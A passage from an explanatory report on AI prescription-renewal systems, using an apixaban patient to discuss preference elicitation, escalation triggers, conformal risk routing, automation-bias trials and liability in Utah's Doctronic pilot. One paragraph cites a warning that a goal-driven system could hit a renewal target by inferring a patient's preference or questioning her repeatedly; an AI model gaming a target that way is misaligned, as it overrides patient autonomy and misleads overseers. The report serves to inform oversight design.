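A clinician should first explain a stroke, a major bleed and a bleed in the brain, then ask about the trade-off using the alternating method from the Canadian study. The interviewers in that study also tested understanding by offering one imaginary drug that reduced both strokes and bleeds and another that only increased bleeds. They excluded anyone who refused the first or accepted the second. In practice, a clinician should respond to a wrong answer with a better explanation. The patient interviews averaged 64 minutes, but they covered four scenarios as well as consent and a memory test, so a single question should take much less time.

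The answer should be stored as a range, with the question that produced it. An invented entry for the woman on apixaban might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | In 400 people like you, apixaban prevents 13 strokes a year. How many extra major bleeds would you accept? |
| Answer | Accepts 12, refuses 14 |
| Bleeds as bad as one stroke (w) | 0.92 to 1.08 |
| Her reason | Her husband nearly died of a stomach bleed |
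| Asked by | Her doctor, 20 May 2026 |
| Ask again | By 20 May 2027, or after a listed event |

At each renewal, the software calculates the lowest w at which apixaban is worth taking. With 1.5 bleeds, this is 0.46, below her range, so her preference supports renewal. With 4 bleeds, it is 1.23, above her range, so the case must go to a clinician before her tablets run out. If the result falls inside her range, the clinician needs to ask her again, because her earlier answer does not determine whether to renew.

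A new medicine or a worse kidney result changes the risks but not necessarily her preference, so the software can usually repeat the calculation with the same w. A bleed, a stroke or a fall with a head injury can change the preference itself, because she then knows more about the outcomes she is weighing. Moving out of her own home might also change how much she fears disability. Devereaux and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's thresholds stayed stable over time, but Fahey notes that patients who had bled on warfarin reported a lower quality of life. The clinician should therefore ask again after these events, whenever a new treatment becomes available, and at least once a year. The yearly question should come before she sees her old answer, or she may simply repeat it.

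The patient's consent to apixaban is also separate from her consent to have software handle the renewals, and she can withdraw either one alone. Before each renewal, the system should tell her what has changed since the last one and ask whether she still wants both, and it should not treat silence as a yes.

Only the patient, or someone with legal authority to decide for her, may change the preference w. A cardiologist may correct the estimated number of bleeds but not w. The system may report that the entry looks out of date, but it should not infer a new value from her behaviour or question her repeatedly until she gives an answer that permits renewal. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, warn that systems built to reach a goal may take shortcuts that conflict with a patient's welfare or autonomy. A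 system with a target for completed renewals could take such a shortcut by inferring a new value or questioning her repeatedly.

Her preference can be the deciding factor when a contraindication is relative, but it cannot override an absolute one. She may refuse apixaban even if every guideline recommends it, but she cannot get it renewed during a serious bleed by saying that she fears strokes more. That fear also does not justify a 5 mg dose after she turns 80 if the label calls for 2.5 mg.

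### Patients who lack capacity

This procedure assumes that the woman has capacity, meaning that she can understand the choice, weigh it and communicate a decision. Capacity can vary between decisions and from day to day. An infection might leave her too confused to compare the risks of stroke and bleeding this week but not next week. The system should not assess capacity itself. It should pass the case to a clinician if she contradicts herself about her medicines or cannot explain the choice in her own words. The clinician can arrange a short-term supply of apixaban if it is still safe for her.

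If she cannot decide, the clinician turns to the person she appointed or, if she appointed nobody, to whoever the law designates. That person should normally try to decide as she would have. Her recorded answer and her reason for it are valuable evidence of what she would have chosen, which is a good reason to ask her while she is well. Population averages are a poor substitute, and the Canadian study excluded patients who scored below 24 out of 30 on a test of memory and thinking.

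Basu mentions a proposal by Earp and colleagues for a personalised predictor, software that would estimate what a particular patient would have wanted. It might help a family that has little else to go on, but its estimate should be clearly labelled and should never authorise a renewal. A predictor trained on this woman's prescriptions might infer from years of uninterrupted apixaban that she greatly feared a stroke, but those renewals would not be evidence of her wishes if the system had kept issuing them without anyone ever asking her.

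## Handing cases to a clinician and making the review effective

The checks described so far can stop a renewal, but a clinician has to prescribe any new dose for the woman on apixaban and decide whether she may take ibuprofen for three days. The clinician needs to receive her case before her tablets run out, with enough information to decide it. The clinician also has to notice when the system is wrong, and trials suggest that physicians often miss such errors.

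### When to escalate

If nobody writes down the triggers for escalation, a case reaches a clinician only if the model happens to classify it as difficult. Six triggers would cover most problems with her renewals.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| A fixed check fails | She turns 80 during the new supply, so 5 mg will be too much |
| A fact is missing or overdue | Her last creatinine result dates from March |
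| Two sources conflict | A hospital recorded a bleed that she says never happened |
| The system has low confidence | She takes "something for my knee" |
| The patient asks for a person | She wonders whether she still needs apixaban |
| A pharmacist raises a concern | The pharmacist has just sold her ibuprofen |

Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy provides three routes to a physician. The system automatically escalates a case if it exceeds unstated complexity thresholds, if information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication of the medicine. The patient can request a physician's review at any point, and the interface must show this option throughout. A pharmacist can send any renewal to a Doctronic physician. To make this easier, the company must label renewals as AI-generated and give pharmacists a direct way to reach its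 physicians.

All three routes could miss a dose that has become too high. The automatic triggers don't include missing data, and an overdue creatinine result doesn't conflict with any other data. The patient will ask for a doctor only if she suspects a problem, and she can't feel that her dose is wrong. Her pharmacist knows her date of birth and may know about the ibuprofen, but probably doesn't know her weight or creatinine. In the later phases of the pilot, the pharmacist may also be the first person to see the prescription.

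Under the agreement, urgent cases are to get immediate attention, but there is no deadline for the rest. A patient who feels well and has two apixaban tablets left might not count as urgent. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) lists unclear escalation rules among the gaps in governing agentic systems. Doctronic's rules are an example because an assessor cannot tell from them which patients a doctor will see, or how soon.

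### What to send with the case

Doctronic must log every decision point, but the agreement does not specify what the physician receives with an escalated case. A full log is useful to an investigator but far too long for a doctor who has five minutes to review the case. The doctor needs the question, when the patient needs an answer, the patient's own words about anything that triggered the escalation, and a link to the full conversation. The handover should also give the dated facts and any gaps, like the note to the original prescriber suggested earlier.

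The doctor must also be able to resolve the case. A doctor who can only approve or refuse a 5 mg renewal cannot lower the patient's dose to 2.5 mg. Doctronic's agreement rules out changes to treatment plans through the renewal platform, so its doctor might have to arrange a separate visit, for which the company usually charges $39. An institution that sets up a system like this should let the reviewing doctor contact the patient, order a test, change the dose and issue a short supply while waiting for a result.

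### Routing by a set limit on wrong acceptances

Most triggers are either met or not, but confidence is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much doubt justifies escalation. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the cut-off from data in *CRC-Router*. Their software either accepts each answer from a medical AI system or escalates the case. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the AI system must decide which of several findings, such as fluid around the lungs, are present.

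The router is meant to limit wrong acceptances, cases that the AI system should have escalated or refused but instead decided alone and got wrong. Li and colleagues measure these as a share of all cases, including the escalated ones. They call the share of cases the system decides alone its coverage.

For each finding, the router uses the predictions of five image classifiers to calculate their average probability that the finding is present, how much they disagree, how uncertain the average is and how uncertain the classifiers are individually. It also measures how unusual the image looks compared with the training images. A small neural network converts these five numbers into a risk score, which estimates the chance that the answer is wrong. The router accepts the answer if the risk score is at or below a threshold.

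To set the threshold, Li and colleagues use conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues described in 2022. It needs a calibration set of n cases with known answers that the developers did not use for training. Each case has a loss of 1 if it is a wrong acceptance and 0 otherwise, and R is the average loss at a given threshold. The method also works for other losses between 0 and 1, provided that a stricter threshold never increases them. A threshold is permissible if

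(n·R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the chosen limit. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen case as if it were certain to be a wrong acceptance. The developer then picks the highest permissible threshold, because it escalates the fewest cases.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 past renewals with known correct decisions and sets the limit at 2%. The formula requires n·R + 1 to be at most 0.02 × 1,001, or 20.02, so the calibration set may contain at most 19 wrong acceptances. With invented results, the choice might look like this:

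| Accept if the risk score is at most | Cases accepted | Wrong acceptances | (n·R + 1) / (n + 1) | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 640 | 9 | 1.00% | Yes |
| 0.05 | 810 | 19 | 1.998% | Yes |
| 0.06 | 835 | 20 | 2.10% | No |

The developer would choose a threshold of 0.05 and escalate 190 of the 1,000 cases. The method is stricter when the calibration set is small. With fewer than 49 calibration cases, no threshold meets a 2% limit, even if the system made no mistakes.

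### How well the router worked

Li and colleagues used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images labelled for 14 findings, and set a 5% limit on wrong acceptances for each finding. Without routing, the classifiers' answers were wrong 9.2% of the time, averaged over the findings. With the router, wrong acceptances fell to 3.9% and coverage was 91.3%. On new images, 13 of the 14 findings met the limit. Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can be an emergency, exceeded it at 5.9%.

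Three simpler methods with about the same coverage had average rates of 4.5%, 4.7% and 6.5%. They met the limit for only 7 to 10 findings, but this count favours the router because the researchers set the other methods' thresholds to match its coverage, not to keep each finding's rate below 5%. The averages are a fairer comparison, and by that measure the router is modestly better than the best simple method.

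The researchers also attached the router to MedRAX, an agent that interprets chest X-rays using a language model and other tools. On CheXpert, another public collection, MedRAX alone had a coverage of 65.6% and a wrong-acceptance rate of 20.9%. The router cut that rate to 4.6% and raised coverage to 68.4%. The wrong-acceptance rate still exceeded the limit for three of the 12 findings, including pneumonia, for which it rose from 1.4% to 6.3%.

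An error limit for each finding can also obscure how often errors affect a patient. With 14 findings and an average wrong-acceptance rate of 3.9%, about one wrong acceptance occurs for every two X-rays (14 × 0.039 ≈ 0.55 per image).

A system can also meet its error limit while approving every unsafe request if such requests are rare. If only 1% of apixaban renewals should be refused or changed, a system that approved them all would be wrong about 1% of the time and would meet a 2% limit without escalating anyone. Similarly, the X-ray router accepted nearly every answer for four findings, including hernia, because the error rate was already below 5%. A developer should therefore also set a limit on the share of unsafe renewals that the system approves, and calibrate it on cases known to be unsafe.

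### Why the limit does not protect one patient

The formula keeps the expected share of wrong acceptances at or below 2% only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling the two groups together would make no statistical difference. Even then, it limits only the average over many cases, so errors can still recur in the same few patients or accumulate over a series, as described earlier.

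A patient's repeated renewals also violate the assumption, because she grows older, her kidney function changes, and each renewal adds an entry to the record that the system reads next time. Her twelfth renewal is therefore not a random draw from the cases used to set the threshold.

A developer could instead treat a series of 12 renewals as a single case, with a loss of 1 if any of them is wrongly accepted. The same formula would then limit the share of patients who receive at least one wrong renewal. But calibration would require nearly three years of records for each patient, collected while the system was already making the decisions. The result would also still be an average over patients.

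### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Escalation helps only if the clinician makes a better decision than the system would have. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, all physicians registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For one group, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

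Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed ones 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. First-choice diagnoses were correct 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. But the scores include the three cases without inserted errors, so the gap on the flawed cases alone was probably larger than 14 points. Either way, the training did not make these physicians reliable at catching errors.

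*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a way to reduce this bias. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a coloured rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. The group given this extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

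The ratings may have worked mainly by pointing to the cases with errors. That would still be useful, but if all three models missed the same error, a green light could make the physician more confident in a wrong answer.

Showing the evidence behind an answer has mixed effects. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 correct ones.

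In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the system's answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions. Those who thought that at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The study did not randomize the sources, and physicians already persuaded by the system's answer may have judged its sources generously. Still, the result complicates the FDA's advice to show clinicians the basis for each recommendation. *AI Consilium* (2026), summarizing earlier work, similarly reports that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI advice in a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues.

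Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

Other trials are more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized crossover trial, the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the researchers counted 12 in which a pathologist adopted its error and became less accurate. The harm was rare largely because the model seldom erred. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between notes written by physicians with and without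 the chatbot's help. This is evidence that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's summaries wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong one.

None of these studies tested prescription renewals, but together they suggest that a doctor's approval catches some errors and that nobody should count it as an independent check without measuring how many it catches. Doctronic must report to Utah how often the doctor and the system agree, but a high rate could mean either that the system is good or that the doctor approves everything.

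### A physician who approves the advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) proposes a way to divide the work between an AI system and a physician. It adapts AMIE, an experimental AI system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. The adapted version, guardrailed AMIE, takes the patient's history but may not give individual medical advice.

After the interview, it prepares a structured clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews both later, so they don't have to be available during the interview. The review takes place in the "clinician cockpit", an interface the researchers developed with its intended users. Only the physician can authorise the diagnosis and treatment plan. The researchers tested this arrangement with actors playing patients and judged the diagnoses and plans after the physician had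 approved them.

This design suits escalated renewals because the system holds back its advice. If it told the woman on apixaban that her prescription was fine, a physician who disagreed would have to persuade her to ignore that advice. But the physician still depends on what the interview covered.

The quality of the final plan does not measure how good the oversight was, because a physician can approve a good draft without reading it. To measure the oversight, researchers would have to plant errors in the notes and count how many the physicians corrected.

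### Software that interrupts the clinician

AI Consult reverses the roles, so that the clinician makes the decisions and the software checks for errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of it at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

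An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits. The new version runs whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the record so far and returns one of three colours. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice the clinician may open. Red opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the final decision.

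Much of Penda's work went into deciding when to run the check and what should trigger a red alert. Penda first tried running it when a patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Early versions also showed too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold but still showed red alerts for missing vital signs.

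The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, with the tool available to about half of the clinicians. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is one fewer treatment error per 13.9 visits, which implies treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without the tool. A clinic with a lower error rate would have less to gain. The share of visits with an initial red result fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes.

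Penda and OpenAI, the model's developer, carried out this study themselves, and the reviewers could judge only what the clinicians had written down. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda facilities to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

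After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial results therefore could not establish whether the tool had a modest benefit or none. Clinicians with the tool wrote better records, and the researchers linked no serious adverse event to it.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It considered 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases. At Penda, clinicians' failure to act fully on good advice was apparently a bigger problem than blind acceptance of bad advice.

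A renewal service could combine the two designs. The system would take the history and prepare the case without advising the patient, and the doctor would record a provisional decision before seeing the system's recommendation. The software would interrupt only if the recommendation differed from the doctor's decision or a fixed rule failed. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnosis whether physicians received it as a first or a second opinion, so doctors can decide first and still benefit from the advice.

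### How many cases to escalate

Reviewing more cases does not always catch more errors. Suppose a service handles 10,000 renewals a month, 200 of which need a change, and its doctors have 50 hours for reviews. The table compares three policies, with invented figures for how many errors reach the doctors and how many the doctors catch.

| Cases escalated | Errors among them | Time per case | Share the doctors catch | Errors caught |
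|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 140 | 6 minutes | 90% | 126 |
| 2,000 | 180 | 1.5 minutes | 60% | 108 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 18 seconds | 30% | 60 |

In this example, reviewing everything catches the fewest errors because the doctors have too little time for each case. But the strictest selection still lets 60 errors through without a doctor seeing them. The best policy depends on how quickly doctors' attention declines as the queue grows, which a service can measure by adding test cases with known errors. The service should also have doctors review a random sample of the renewals that the system didn't escalate, to find out what errors it is missing.

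Hiring more doctors would let the service escalate more cases without rushing them, but it would reduce some of the savings that justified the system. Removing needless escalations is cheaper. If many patients trigger a review because their recorded weight is out of date, the system can ask them to weigh themselves first. A long queue also harms patients, since an escalation that nobody answers in time has the same effect as a refusal.

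### The dose question from start to finish

On Tuesday 10 November 2026, the system begins the renewal described earlier. The patient has tablets until Friday evening and turns 80 on Saturday. A score like CRC-Router's might well let a 5 mg renewal through, because she closely resembles patients whose 5 mg renewals were correct. The fixed dose rule stops it. The system asks her to weigh herself and sends the case to a doctor with this note:

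| Part of the note | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Which dose of apixaban should she take from 14 November? |
| Answer needed by | Noon on Friday 13 November |
| Reason for escalation | She turns 80 on Saturday and appears to weigh less than 60 kg |
| Weight | 58.4 kg on her own scales today; 58 kg at the clinic in July 2025 |
| Creatinine | 1.1 mg/dL on 10 March 2026; test overdue |
| Painkillers | None, according to the patient today |
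| Her preference | Considers a major bleed about as bad as a stroke (20 May 2026) |
| Not established | Current kidney function; any recent treatment elsewhere |

On Wednesday the doctor phones her, confirms her weight and decides on 2.5 mg twice daily from Saturday. The doctor also orders the overdue creatinine test, in case it reveals a kidney problem, then writes the new prescription and schedules it for Friday morning.

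On Thursday she hurts her knee and buys ibuprofen. When the software repeats its checks on Friday, she mentions this, so it holds the prescription. It returns the case to the same doctor, with the change since Wednesday at the top. The doctor asks how she hurt her knee and whether she has any bleeding, advises her to stop the ibuprofen, suggests another painkiller and releases the prescription. She starts the new tablets on Saturday.

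If the doctor hasn't answered by noon on Friday, the system must alert a second, on-duty clinician. The institution should decide in advance what that person may do without the full history. For this patient, a few more days at 5 mg would probably be safer than no apixaban. If she isn't bleeding and has stopped the ibuprofen, the second clinician could authorise a short supply of her old dose and leave the dose change to Monday.

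## Assigning responsibility for each decision

If the second clinician authorises three more days at 5 mg and the woman on apixaban has a serious bleed on Sunday, she may want an explanation, compensation or an admission that someone made a mistake. Different people may owe her each of these.

### Answerability, liability and fault

People are answerable for a decision if they have a duty to explain it and to correct any error. A person or company is legally liable for harm if a court can order them to pay for it. Someone is at fault if they did less than others could reasonably expect and this contributed to the harm.

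The second clinician is answerable for the extra days at 5 mg but probably not at fault, because leaving the patient without apixaban would have been riskier. People and institutions can also be liable without being at fault. A hospital, for example, usually has to pay for an employed doctor's negligence, even if its managers did everything they should have.

A doctor who sees a patient, chooses a dose and signs the prescription is answerable for a mistake and usually at fault, and the doctor or the employer is liable. When a chain of automated steps makes the decision, these responsibilities fall to different people. An engineer may have left out the rule about 80th birthdays because nobody asked for it. A medical director may have approved the drug list without seeing the code, and a manager may have given reviewers 18 seconds per case. The prescription may carry the name of a doctor who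 never opened the file. Each can blame someone else, and the patient may find nobody who can explain why she received the wrong dose.

### Whether one clinician should carry the responsibility

Lawton and colleagues (2024) argue that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI. They criticize the usual arrangement, in which software recommends and a clinician approves, because it can reduce the clinician's role to quickly checking the software while leaving them legally accountable for recommendations they could neither fully understand nor control.

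Madeleine Clare Elish makes a related argument about blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), using accidents in aviation and nuclear power. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, a human operator with little control can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The two arguments concern different harms, since an insurer may pay the whole claim against a doctor who still loses the trust of patients and colleagues.

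There is a good case for keeping one licensed person responsible anyway. If six people share responsibility for a renewal, each may assume that another has checked it. A patient needs someone she can call, and she shouldn't have to work out which software component failed before complaining. A doctor who could lose their licence also has a reason to refuse to work with an unsafe system.

That last argument works only if the doctor can refuse and refusing changes what the system does. A doctor whose name appears on 10,000 renewals a month can't realistically check them. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, wants AI to support clinicians' decisions and not replace them. But in a joint letter to the chair of Utah's medical board, it wrote that developers must be accountable for how their models perform.

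Much of the disagreement goes away if one person is responsible for explaining to the patient what happened and getting any errors corrected, without automatically taking the blame or paying the damages. Liability can fall mainly on the company that runs the system and profits from it, while fault depends on what each person knew and could have changed.

Clinicians seem to expect to keep responsibility for decisions. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Participants worked in university hospitals, community hospitals and outpatient care. The researchers used reflexive thematic analysis, developing themes by interpreting the transcripts.

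One of the five themes Mache and colleagues identified is "delegating action without delegating responsibility". Participants expected less routine administration but more work checking outputs, handling exceptions and supervising the system. Another theme is that meaningful human control depends on how the organisation arranges the work. The researchers sent interview requests to 30 clinics and departments, which passed them on to staff, so the participants were volunteers and the response rate is unknown. The interviews also dealt largely with expectations of future systems. They can't show how often clinicians get blamed for an agent's mistakes, but they suggest that employers should count supervision as work and schedule time for it.

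### Who answers in Utah

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each prescription in its pilots carries the licence and national identification number of a physician, who is the prescriber of record. This includes prescriptions from Nolla, whose system diagnoses and treats mild acne. In the first stage of such a pilot, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. If both overlook a pregnancy, the prescription identifies at most one of them.

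Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy protects some named prescribers from professional discipline. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce the rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a clinician who works for Doctronic and relies on its system. This protection applies only if the clinician's sole part in the prescription renewal is to serve as the named prescriber, without dealing directly with the patient or another health care provider. Reviewing a renewal goes beyond that role, so the protection probably matters most for renewals that the named prescriber never sees.

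The condition about contact is awkward because a named prescriber who notices a problem and phones the woman about her nosebleeds may lose the protection, while one who never opens her file keeps it. Its purpose is sensible, since a doctor who talks to a patient should meet the usual standards. But the state could protect a doctor for stepping in to correct the system without excusing poor care during the call.

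In its published FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy nevertheless describes the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched". At best, the standards are formally unchanged, but the division has promised not to enforce some of them.

The protection does not extend to lawsuits, and injured patients keep all their legal remedies. The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining its service. Doctronic must also cover the AI office's and the licensing division's losses from claims that arise from its work under the agreement.

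| Who | Role in a wrong renewal | Can the patient seek compensation? | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named prescriber | Supplies the name and licence | Yes | No discipline for being named, if the conditions hold |
| Doctronic | Runs the system | Yes, though courts have not settled the extent of its liability | The state can end the agreement |
| AI office and licensing division | Approve the drug list and the level of review | The agreement preserves any remedy she has; Doctronic covers the agencies' losses | Political and public criticism |
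| Pharmacist | Dispenses the drug and can question the renewal | Yes, under the usual rules | Usual professional discipline |

The state makes some of the most important decisions, but the indemnity gives it little financial reason to be careful. Utah Department of Commerce officials stress in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the AI office has "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". The office is therefore answerable for letting the pilot continue. The indemnity protects the agencies only as long as Doctronic can pay.

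It is less clear who makes the decision when no doctor reviews a renewal. The agreement allows Doctronic to authorise the renewal using AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy similarly wrote in its May memorandum that, in practice, Doctronic exercises the clinical judgement that exposes conventional prescribers to malpractice claims. Under the company's current terms, however, each renewal counts as the named physician's practice of medicine, even if that physician never looked at it.

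A patient may not know whether a doctor was involved in a decision. In Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the company tells patients that a physician does not need to approve each renewal. But about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that a licensed practitioner had to authorise every renewal.

Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether the company will bear the same responsibility as the doctor who signs. She told Marketplace, in an interview summarised by Stanford Law School, that the courts have not settled the question, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

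### The dispute over Doctronic's terms

In its terms of service, Doctronic once claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It also denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed changing all three provisions because the company could use them in court to limit its duty of care. The office had signed the agreement about six months earlier, and patients had been using the service since January.

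Doctronic made most of the changes. The table compares the state's requests with Doctronic's *Terms of Service* as they stood in November 2026.

| What the state wanted | Terms for Utah renewals in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Remove the denial of malpractice liability and put nothing in its place | The denial is gone |
| Stop denying a doctor–patient relationship | A relationship exists with the physician of record |
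| Lift the $200 or six-month cap | That cap no longer applies, but the company's liability stops at the limits of its insurance or its affiliated medical practices' insurance |

A version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* from June already contained these changes, though it was on a separate company site and may not have been in force. That version described renewals as issued under a physician's "supervision", a word that no longer appears in the November section on renewals.

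The new terms are much better for patients, but they still protect the company. Disputes must go to individual arbitration, without a jury or class action, unless they qualify for an exception such as small claims. A patient can opt out of arbitration by writing to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms. The company also excludes indirect and punitive damages as far as the law allows. If the woman knowingly conceals her ibuprofen and later sues, Doctronic may ask her to cover its losses to the extent that the claim results from her false answer.

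The remaining cap is hard to assess because it depends on the insurance policy. According to Stanford Law School, Doctronic describes its cover as a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, but it has not published the limits or exclusions in its terms. The limits matter because a software error can harm many people at once. In a hypothetical case where a policy paid at most $3 million a year and the same faulty dose rule injured 30 patients, they would receive an average of at most $100,000 each. An assessor should ask for the policy's actual limits and whether it covers renewals that no doctor reviewed.

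The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says it requires malpractice cover or self-insurance for every pilot and bans broad disclaimers of liability. Neither requirement appears in the agreement that Doctronic signed in October 2025, so they may come from an amendment. A ban on "broad" disclaimers could still allow a cap on liability.

### The law outside Utah

The European Union is placing more liability on software makers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was at fault.

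A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers can't limit this liability by contract, so a cap like Doctronic's would have no effect on such a claim. National law still governs claims over a doctor's own negligence.

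The EU's AI Act sets rules for oversight but not for compensation. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months of logs would cover only about two 90-day renewals, too short a period to trace an error that began earlier.

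These duties are not yet in force. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A renewal system that counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment would normally fall under the 2028 date.

In the United States, liability for medical harm is mainly a matter of state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that someone else shares the blame.

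Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would divide responsibility differently. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI to serve a client, if the developers disclose how it works. That is close to the arrangement Lawton and colleagues fear, though this protection might not cover a renewal that no professional sees.

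The Healthy Technology Act would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. Doctronic has Utah's permission, but the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot as of July 2026. The bill would not settle who pays when such a prescriber makes a mistake.

### Naming who answers before launch

An institution can decide who is responsible for each kind of decision, even though it can't change liability law. It should name one person or body for each and give them the power and time to intervene. The table shows a possible arrangement for a hospital that runs its own renewal service, with illustrative time limits.

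| Decision | Who answers | Power to intervene | Time to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which drugs and dose rules the system uses | Medical director | Remove a drug or block a rule | Before each release |
| Installing a new model or software version | Head of engineering | Restore the previous version | Within an hour |
| A renewal that a doctor reviews before issue | Reviewing doctor | Phone the patient, order tests, change the dose | Six minutes per case, or longer if needed |
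| A renewal that no doctor reviews before issue | Medical director | Suspend all renewals of that drug | Within an hour |
| An escalated case that nobody has answered | Duty clinician | Issue a short supply | Before the tablets run out |
| Whether the service continues | Hospital safety committee | Shut it down | The same day |

The medical director's name should also go on renewals that no doctor reviews before issue, so that the prescription identifies the person who controls the rules rather than an employee who only supplied a licence. If the medical director is unwilling to sign on those terms, the hospital learns something important about the system before any patient uses it.

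Each person should accept the role in writing and have a deputy for nights and holidays. When someone leaves, the hospital must name a successor before that person's access ends. The hospital should also test the arrangement. For example, a safety officer could report a fictional dose error on a Sunday evening and measure how long someone takes to suspend apixaban renewals. A medical director who needs the vendor's permission to suspend renewals doesn't have enough authority to answer for the decision.

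The contract with the vendor should specify who pays for which failures, how much insurance each side carries and how quickly the vendor must hand over evidence. Otherwise, the hospital may have to answer to a patient for a decision it can't reconstruct.

### What the decision log must hold

Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to keep a log, but does not specify what the log must contain or how long the company must keep it. For each action, the log should record the data the system received, the versions of its rules and models, what it did, who had authorised it to act and who reviewed the result. Nobody should be able to alter an entry without leaving a trace.

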